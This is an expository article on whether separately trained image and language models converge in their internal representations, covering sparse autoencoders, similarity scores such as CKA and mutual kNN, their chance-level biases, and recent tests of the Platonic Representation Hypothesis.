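# Representational convergence across AI models and the prospect of a universal explanation vocabulary

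## What would it mean for different models to share a vocabulary?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and produces a new list of numbers. This list is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the list is a neuron. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by working out what these numbers encode. They mostly study one network at a time, and they have to redo much of the work when a new network replaces the old one. If separately trained networks encoded the same things in forms that researchers could match up, people might be able to explain what all of them do with one explanation vocabulary, a fixed set of terms that are each tied to something measurable inside a model.

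Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network reads three sentences: "A cat slept on the sofa", "A car stood in the drive" and "A cat slept under the car". The activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If each pair is treated as a point, the third sentence is at distance 1 from each of the others, which are about 1.41 apart. This mapping from inputs to points is the layer's representation. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a language model produces a separate list for every word or piece of a word, but distances work in the same way. An image model also turns a photograph of a cat under a car into a point in its own space. Text and images are different modalities, or types of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models of both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they scale.

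### Why single neurons make poor terms

In the toy layer, the first neuron tracks cats and the second tracks cars, so both are easy to name. Real neurons are rarely this simple. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To look for a common element, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no obvious common element. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they make the connections between neurons harder to interpret, because a neuron with five meanings that feeds another with five creates 25 possible links to untangle.

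The same essay suggests why this happens. One layer of InceptionV1 has a dedicated car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same spot in a picture, so later layers can still tell them apart, and the network saves a neuron. This packing is called superposition, which means that a layer encodes more features (properties of the input, usually thought of as directions in activation space) than it has dimensions.

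Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, using a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

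An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that use these directions interfere with one another, so one active feature looks like weak activation of several others. The network can filter out most of this interference if few features are active at once.

Superposition in large language models is less certain than the literature often implies. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of interpretable features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions, as direct evidence of superposition, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for such models. Neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them, and the extraction methods can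 return interpretable features where there is no superposition. Models also do more than keep features apart. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that related features overlap in a useful way, with the angle between them encoding their relationship. Even so, these findings do not make the single neuron an adequate unit of explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders, and why a latent is not a feature

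The usual tool for finding better units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it works in two steps:

z = TopK(W(a − b))

rebuilt activation = zD

Here a is the activation and b is a learned offset. The matrix W computes a score for each of the autoencoder's units, or latents, which normally far outnumber the numbers in a. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The dictionary D holds one direction per latent, and zD adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its score. (Gao and colleagues also add b back at the end. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to several models, omits that step, as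 does the version here.) Training adjusts W, b and D to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Earlier designs had no TopK and instead penalised the total size of the scores, which had the side effect of shrinking them.

A person, or often another language model, then reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and labels it. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

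These latents depend on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the model, so it is misleading to call them the model's features, as many authors do. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. In the toy layer with k = 2, two latents suffice, one for cats and one for cars, and the third sentence activates both. With k = 1 and three latents, the autoencoder can still rebuild every sentence perfectly by giving "cat with car" its own latent, although the network is unchanged.

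Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, concluded that no single size of autoencoder yields a complete list of indivisible units. They trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of a large one for GPT-2, and many of the large one's latents split into simpler parts. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others, including a less helpful one for words that start with a capital E. They also moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller ones had missed.

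A latent can also fail to activate where it should. Barez and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. They also report that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. So when the latents of two models don't match, the cause may be the autoencoders rather than a difference between the models.

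Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and the inputs combine those features richly enough, then only one efficient dictionary exists. Larger autoencoders should then recover more of it, beginning with the most common features. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary. However, about 30% of the features had no stable match, and the theory requires a well-chosen k. Both sets of findings would fit if common features were stable and rarer ones less so.

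Here, a latent belongs to an autoencoder, while a feature is a property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) defines a feature's value as depending only on the text, so the feature exists whether or not any model encodes it. Without a definition like this, it is hard to say what it would mean for two models to have "the same" feature.

### Three kinds of sharing

Claims that models are alike internally conflate at least three kinds of similarity. Two models may arrange inputs in the same way, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. They may encode the same individual features. Or the labels attached to their features may mean the same thing to the people who read them.

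The first is the easiest to define. Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, a table that records, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their two activations (multiply matching entries and add up). If two models have the same kernel, their inputs form the same shape. That does not give them the same units. Take a second model, B, whose layer is that of the toy model turned by 45 degrees:

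| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A cat slept on the sofa | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A car stood in the drive | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| A cat slept under the car | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

All distances and inner products are the same in both columns, so any score based on them will show a perfect match. But the first neuron in B measures cat minus car and the second measures cat plus car, so a dictionary entry that reads "neuron 1: cats" is correct for A but not for B.

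Such a rotation can change a model's axes without changing its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can transform a word embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) and undo the transformation in the next set of weights. The same can be done in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds. It cannot be done where a function acts on each neuron separately, because the function's output depends on the choice of axes.

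B still has a cat direction, which now runs along a diagonal, and anyone who knew the rotation could find it. But the arrangement of the points alone doesn't identify it, because cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car, or any other pair of axes, describe the three points as exactly as cat and car do. Preferring one pair requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, which an SAE builds in.

Two models can also share features but arrange sentences differently. Suppose a third model encodes cats and cars on the same axes as A but makes the car signal three times as strong, which puts the three sentences at (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). In A, the sentence about the cat under the car is equally far from the other two, but in this model it is three times as far from the cat on the sofa as from the car in the drive.

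Labels can mislead about whether two models share a feature. Gao and colleagues recall a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the broader explanation "stop" still scored well. If another model had a unit that was active for every use of "stop", the two could easily get the same label. Models may also share a feature that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues imagine the protein-folding system AlphaFold discovering a chemical structure before any chemist understands it.

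### Early claims of universality

The question is older than large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers then looked for the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

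In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. These figures are discouraging because the conditions were about as favourable as one could ask for. But the networks could still have learned the same things. When Li and colleagues used weighted sums of neurons in one network to predict single neurons in the other, they could predict a first-layer neuron fairly well from an average of 4.7 neurons, and a second-layer neuron from 2.5. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks but use different axes, a small-scale version of the rotation problem. In the three deeper layers, even unrestricted sums predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

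Five years later, Olah and colleagues made the bolder claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. This was the last of three propositions that they called speculative. They had seen detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They also raised a difficulty that researchers still face, which is that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will correlate strongly across photographs even though they are different features.

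If the claim held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers might compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence in 2026 better supports a weak form of universality, in which models share recurring computations, than a strong form, in which their internal representations converge.

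### What a universal vocabulary would have to do

A periodic table for models would need more than a list of features that turn up often. It would have to meet five requirements.

1. An entry means the same thing in every model. A high correlation between two latents is not enough, given the fur and the dog bodies. The two should also part company with other properties of the input at the same places.

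2. The entries cover most of what each model encodes. This is hard even for one model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the versions rebuilt from 16 million latents, its accuracy at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power.

3. Changing an entry changes the output in the way its meaning would predict. Information can sit in an activation without the model making any use of it. Barez and colleagues therefore count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it.

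4. New models can join without a rebuild. If every new model meant fitting the whole vocabulary again, the meanings of existing entries could shift each time, and old explanations would go out of date along with the old models.

5. People can understand the entries. This is separate from the other four, since models might agree perfectly on a set of features that no human being could put into words. Barez and colleagues note that most research has gone into concepts people readily grasp, and that the others remain underexplored.

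## How is the similarity of two representations measured, and when do the scores mislead?

Unlike the other two kinds of sharing, arrangement can be measured without first deciding what a model's features are. Researchers give two models the same inputs, or matched ones such as photographs and their captions, and compare the resulting arrangements. How closely these agree is the models' representational alignment. Researchers have proposed many scores for it, and the choice of score can change the conclusion. Three come up often in the debate about convergence: the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA).

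### Three scores for six words

Suppose two models, P and Q, each have a layer with one neuron, and both read the same six words. Each word's activation is a single number, so the distance between two words is the difference between their numbers.

| Word | P | Q | Two nearest in P | Two nearest in Q | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
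| horse | 3 | 6 | dog, cat | car, dog | 1 |
| car | 10 | 8 | bus, train | horse, bus | 1 |
| bus | 12 | 12 | car, train | train, car | 2 |
| train | 15 | 15 | bus, car | bus, car | 2 |

The models agree about most things, but Q puts the horse closer to the car than to the dog. Mutual kNN compares the lists of neighbours:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_P(i) ∩ N_Q(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs, N_P(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in P (leaving out i itself), and the bars give the number of neighbours that appear in both sets. With k = 2, the models share 10 neighbours out of 12, which gives a score of 0.83. The score ignores the order of the neighbours, so the bus counts as full agreement even though it is closest to the car in P and to the train in Q. It also ignores the distances themselves and everything beyond the k nearest.

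Huh and colleagues chose this score after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also counts how similar a model finds unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had made it before seeing the weak result.

CKA owes its popularity to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To compute the usual linear version, put P's activations in a table X with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for Q to get Y. Then:

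linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for every pairing of a neuron in P with a neuron in Q, and the entry is far from zero if the two neurons rise and fall together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The numerator also equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two models' kernels, so CKA compares the similarities between inputs even though the formula is written in terms of neurons. Large entries dominate this sum, so the score mostly reflects each model's main directions of variation. With one neuron per model, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.94 for the six words.

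RSA comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model, replaces them with their ranks, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation(rank(D_P), rank(D_Q))

Six words make 15 pairs, and the RSA score is 0.90. The rankings differ most for the horse and the car, which are the seventh-closest pair in P and the second-closest in Q. Like CKA, RSA uses every pair, but it keeps only the order of their distances, so the score doesn't reflect how much larger one distance is than another. For longer activations, researchers often use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them.

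### What the scores ignore

Multiplying all of a model's activations by the same number changes none of the three scores. Rotating the activations also leaves mutual kNN, linear CKA and RSA with cosine distance unchanged. For example, the toy models A and B, whose layers differ by a 45-degree rotation, have a linear CKA of exactly 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation, but this is true only of versions such as the one with correlation distance, which subtracts each activation's own average. A rotation can change that average.

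Stretching a single axis does change CKA. The third toy model, whose car signal is stronger, has a linear CKA of 0.85 with A. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for counting the stretch, even though the next layer's weights could undo it, as they could any other invertible linear transformation. The first is a theorem about scores that ignore all such transformations. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a score is the same for every representation whose activations are linearly independent, however different the models are. The second is that scale carries information, because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar main directions, and so with similar distances between inputs.

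No choice of similarity score is neutral. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that each score in effect measures how well a restricted type of map could recover one representation from the other. Two representations that look different when only rotations are allowed may be identical under a more flexible map. Model stitching instead feeds one model's activations into another to test whether the second model can use them.

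### Wide layers look alike by accident

A CKA of 0.8 sounds high, but two tables of random numbers can get the same score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the width of the layers, meaning the number of neurons. If two models have nothing in common, the true covariance between any neuron in one and any neuron in the other is zero. An estimate from n inputs will still be slightly off, and for neurons with a variance of 1 its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares can't cancel out, so if the layers have d_x and d_y neurons, the total is:

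expected squared cross-covariance = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

This is essentially the top of the CKA fraction. When both layers have d neurons, the top comes to about d²/n and the bottom to about d + d²/n, because each neuron also covaries with itself. Dividing both by d gives:

linear CKA of unrelated data ≈ (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.33 for layers of 512 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Murphy and colleagues use a slightly more exact approximation, which reduces to d/(d + n + 1) when both layers have d neurons and there are n inputs. This gives 0.976 for 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, the same CKA that Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured on random data of that size in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

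This happens because random activations are nearly at right angles to one another in a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, so each input resembles only itself. Both kernels therefore have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and the matching diagonals produce a high CKA score. A corrected version, debiased CKA, sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for their removal. It lowered Tang and colleagues' score to 0.001.

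The error can easily produce a false finding. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with fMRI and MEG brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they instead shuffled which recording went with which picture, the score fell slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero in both controls. On the real data, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

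Width also inflates the score of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share a signal and have a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured CKA rises towards 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

The problem mostly doesn't affect RSA, because the distances in two unrelated models are about as likely to correlate negatively as positively. Mutual kNN has a chance level, but it doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among the k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. For the six words it is 0.4, so their score of 0.83 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seemed.

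However, a mutual kNN score at k = 10 is a much finer test on a large set of inputs than on a small one. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a set of 1,024 but the closest 0.001% of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a small set, two models may share a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 to a million, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour in the image model DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. In the larger set, an image model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are good, but they count as a disagreement.

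### Searching through the layers

The other distortion comes from depth. It is rarely obvious which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so researchers often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. Even if every score is pure luck, the best of 2,304 will tend to be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues give an upper limit for unrelated models:

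expected best score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

M is the number of pairs, μ is the average chance score, σ describes how widely chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The limit rises slowly with M, since going from 144 pairs to 2,304 increases the second term by only about a quarter. The true effect may be smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

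Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two distortions often add up. Both make bigger models look more alike, as the platonic representation hypothesis also predicts.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose measuring the chance level directly instead of deriving a separate correction for each score. Their method, null calibration, has four steps.

1. Compute the score, s, with the inputs correctly paired.
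2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that its activation for one input meets the other model's activation for a different one, and compute the score again. Do this many times (at least 200, they suggest). Each model keeps its width and its internal arrangement, and only the correspondence between the two disappears.
3. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and read off a critical value, τ. At the usual 5% level with 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
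4. Rescale the real score so that τ becomes 0 and the highest possible score, s_max, stays where it is:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

For example, suppose two narrow models have a CKA of 0.60 and a critical value of 0.35, while two wide models have a CKA of 0.85 and a critical value of 0.81. The calibrated scores are 0.25/0.65, or 0.38, for the narrow pair and 0.04/0.19, or 0.21, for the wide pair. The wide pair has a lower calibrated score despite its higher CKA because most of that CKA was due to chance.

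If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled score must be too. In each round, one applies a single shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole grid of scores and keeps the maximum. The critical value then comes from these maxima. All layers get the same shuffle because they are related, and separate shuffles would break that relationship too. Calibrating each layer pair on its own and then choosing the best one is not enough. Gröger and colleagues tried this, and the scores still rose with model depth.

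Tests on artificial data, where the right answer is known, compared raw CKA with the calibrated score. For unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, raw CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The calibrated method's false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. When the data shared a signal, the method detected it more reliably as the signal grew stronger. For pairs of models made of pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers each, the highest raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, but the highest calibrated score did not.

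Calibrated CKA came out very close to debiased CKA in these tests. This is reassuring, but it also means that the method adds little when someone compares one pair of layers with CKA. It is more useful for scores that have no known correction and for searches over many layers, and the evidence on image and text models involves both. (There it removes most of the upward trend in CKA but leaves the trend in mutual kNN almost unchanged.)

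### Beating chance is a low bar

A calibrated score above zero is evidence that two models are related, which few people would have doubted for competent models that have seen matching inputs. All 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested scored above chance on both CKA and mutual kNN. Even a score far above chance can be small. With a million inputs and k = 10, chance is 0.00001, so a mutual kNN of 0.01 would be a thousand times higher than chance even though the models disagreed about 99% of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues argue that a large multiple of chance is no sign of convergence if the overlap itself is tiny, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no ground-truth scale.

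Untrained models are another sensible baseline, besides shuffled pairs. To test whether similarity can reveal that one language model derives from another, Tang and colleagues gave 200 prompts to seven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none of which was derived from another. Debiased CKA averaged 0.69 across the pairs. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46. Training made the models more alike, but roughly two-thirds of the score was present without it, which a comparison with shuffled pairs would miss. The untrained models' agreement probably reflects the prompts, since prompts with words in common will have similar representations in almost any network. When Gröger and colleagues fed random noise through unrelated random networks, the calibrated CKA was zero.

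Separately trained models can also have high similarity scores, which makes it hard to use similarity as proof of copying. At one layer, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B had a debiased CKA of 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, slightly higher than the 0.674 it had with its own instruction-tuned version.

Calibration can't make up for a poor choice of inputs either. If all the test images show animals, shuffling won't reveal how two models arrange vehicles. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, raise this objection to shuffling-based corrections in general. They also prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so even the debiased version is only an approximation. Their alternative measures the distance between the two kernels instead of dividing one quantity by another. It can be estimated without bias, and the error shrinks as researchers sample more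 inputs and neurons, however complex the inputs are. But a distance has no fixed maximum, so it is harder to say what counts as a large one. When inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, shuffling also has to account for the groups, or the critical value will be wrong.

Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing its realistic maximum as well as its chance level. Even two good models of the same modality do not reach the formal maximum of 1. On a standard set of photographs, Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of about 0.95 between image models of the same family and about 0.82 between image models of different families. An RSA of 0.5 between an image model and a language model is therefore closer to the realistic maximum than a comparison with 1 suggests, although how close depends on which of these two figures is used as the maximum.

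The ceiling also makes different scores easier to compare. In the same experiments, pairs of image and language models reached 83–92% of the image models' ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA. These results are compatible because three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Models that agree on those few directions therefore get a high CKA score, but their RSA score also drops for every pair of inputs that they rank differently.

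## Do image and text models converge as they improve?

In the best-known claim about representational alignment, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues hypothesised that even networks with different training goals and types of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". By this they mean a representation of which events in the world tend to occur together. For example, a photograph of a cat under a car and a sentence about the same scene record the same event. They argue that a model trained on enough photographs and one trained on enough sentences will place that event in much the same position relative to other events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, which correspond here to images and text.

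Researchers disagree sharply about the hypothesis. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the field considers it obvious and the other half considers it obviously wrong. One reason may be that it combines several claims, each of which could be true without the next: that models are alike, that they are becoming more alike, that they will end up close, and that they are converging on reality. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical critique, accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from the mathematics, which only compares relations between inputs. This seems right. Two models trained on the internet could agree because they learned the same habits of photographers and writers, and a similarity score can't distinguish that from a shared understanding of the world.

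### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 image models on 19 classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, counting a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They then grouped the models by performance and computed the average mutual kNN score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models in the better-performing groups had more similar internal representations.

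The result is suggestive, but the models differed in more than ability. Forty-nine were small networks of one design, trained on almost as many different image collections, some of them synthetic. A model trained only on artificial patterns is likely to recognise objects poorly and to have an unusual representation. Better training data could therefore explain both the higher ability and the greater similarity.

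The hypothesis depends more on the comparison of language models with image models. The researchers ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through image models and the images' captions through language models. They then reported the mutual kNN score, again with k = 10, for the best-matching layers of each pair of models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

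Language models that predicted web text better were more closely aligned with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP was more closely aligned with the language models than the other image models were, as expected from its training on images paired with captions, and its alignment fell after it was fine-tuned on image classification. Language models' alignment with DINOv2, an image model, also rose with their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

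However, the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a sign of major differences. They expected some limit because captions leave out some of what a photograph shows, and a photograph can't express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, they used a language model to summarise detailed captions at several lengths and found that less detailed captions gave lower alignment.

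### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and image models with null calibration, which rescales each score against scores for shuffled pairs. Across their 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so calibration removed much of the trend but not all of it. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85.

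Gröger and colleagues found that better models agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. CKA compares every pair of inputs and mutual kNN only close ones, so the contrast between their results suggests that convergence is local, but doesn't show whether it includes distances. To test this, they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are close together, and found no alignment after calibration. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, the narrower claim that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the platonic version, since two models with the same overall shape must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

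Video gave a similar result. As language models improved, they aligned more closely with video encoders when measured by mutual kNN, but not by CKA. The trend appeared only with the two largest of the four encoders, which suggests that a weak model can limit alignment however good the other model is.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that comparing CKA with mutual kNN changes two things at once. CKA covers the whole set of inputs, but it also depends on numerical similarities, which mutual kNN ignores once it has found the neighbours. To separate the two, the paper links all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network and counts the links that two models share. This score covers the whole set but ignores distances once the network is built.

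Take the toy models P and Q again, which place cat, dog, horse, car, bus and train at 0, 1, 3, 10, 12, 15 and at 0, 1, 6, 8, 12, 15. In both, the shortest network runs from cat to dog to horse to car to bus to train. All five links match, so the score is 1. But the link from horse to car is 7 long in P and 2 long in Q. A stricter version of the score multiplies each shared link by a weight that shrinks as the two lengths diverge:

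weight = exp(−|log d_P − log d_Q| / τ)

Here d_P and d_Q are the lengths in the two models after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 1, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer, and the score for P and Q drops to 0.64. With τ = 0.01, only the two links of identical length still count, and the score is 0.40.

You et al. applied these scores, with calibration, to image and language models. The share of matching links generally rose with model capability, as mutual kNN did. When they required distances to agree more closely, alignment weakened and the trend flattened, both for neighbours and for the whole network. This suggests that CKA loses its trend because it depends on distances, not because it covers the whole set. However, the new score is still partly local, because at least half the links in any such network join an input to its nearest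 neighbour, so agreement about neighbours will also raise it.

### What happens in a larger pool

Gröger and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs, while Koepke and colleagues used them only as queries and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large pools. With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the mutual kNN score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original pool to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that survived in the largest pools were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

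Some decline was inevitable, because comparing ten neighbours tests finer similarities in a larger pool. Pairs of models from the same modality are a more informative comparison, and their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the pool grew. Some of these pairs were easy cases, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder share no training recipe, and their score also fell much less than that of any pair of an image model and a language model. Over the same range, same-modality scores fell by at most half, while the cross-modal score for the nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold.

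Koepke and colleagues also tested more mundane explanations for the decline, but it remained when they reselected the best layers for each pool, used larger models or switched model families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, raised the scores overall but did not remove the decline. They found the same decline when they compared video and audio models with a language model in pools of up to 100,000.

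The score hardly changes with pool size, however, if the number of neighbours, k, is always 1% of the pool (10,000 in a pool of a million). The trend with language ability also depends on k. In the pool of a million, better language models were more aligned with DINOv2 at k = 10,000 but not at k = 10.

This is the basis of Koepke and colleagues' reply to the Aristotelian hypothesis. In a varied collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a vehicle, about 1% of the collection, may just be the other vehicles. On their reading, the "local" agreement that survived calibration was agreement about broad categories, and the local and global scores measured the same coarse overlap.

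Their experiments support the first half of this argument better than the second. A neighbourhood of 1% is clearly coarse, but if CKA and mutual kNN measured the same overlap, calibration should have affected their trends similarly, and it didn't. The distinction between links and distances explains this more easily. As language models improve, they may group pictures more like image models do, without the distances between groups becoming more similar.

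### Missing information or different organisation?

Low agreement might reflect the captions more than the models. A caption for a photograph of a red car in the rain may mention neither the colour nor the rain, and a language model can't represent details missing from its input. The pairing is also artificial, because many captions would suit the same photograph and vice versa.

Koepke and colleagues tested how much the pairing matters using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added these extra versions on one side, the mutual kNN score fell, even though they counted any version of the right item as a match. If one caption has twelve images, each image's nearest neighbours will mostly be the other eleven, while the caption's nearest neighbours must be captions of something else. They accept that this is a flaw in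 the score and not a sign that the representations differ. An adapted score, which fixes the radius of the neighbourhood and merges the versions of each item, stayed stable. So this test undermines the original measurement but provides little evidence about convergence.

Their test of missing information is more revealing. They again used Gemini, this time to write captions of increasing length for the ImageNet validation photographs. If missing information were the main problem, longer captions should have closed the gap. Agreement between image and language models rose at first but levelled off at 100–250 words. Agreement between two image models or between two language models was high throughout. Even at 500 words, cross-modal agreement was only a little over half of the image models' ceiling on RSA, though much closer to it on CKA.

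Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities organise fine detail differently. They suggest that image and language models have overlapping "Umwelten", the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. To locate the overlap, they compared the main directions of variation in the representations of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B. With only the top three directions, the RSA score between the models was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. Adding them barely affected the agreement between two image models or between two language models, so these other directions are not just noise.

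One of their results doesn't fit this account well. Among photographs of the same ImageNet class, RSA between image and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a larger share than for all the photographs. If the models disagreed mainly about fine detail, we would expect a smaller share within a class, where only fine detail distinguishes the pictures. However, the ceiling may be lower within a class, which would make the percentages hard to compare.

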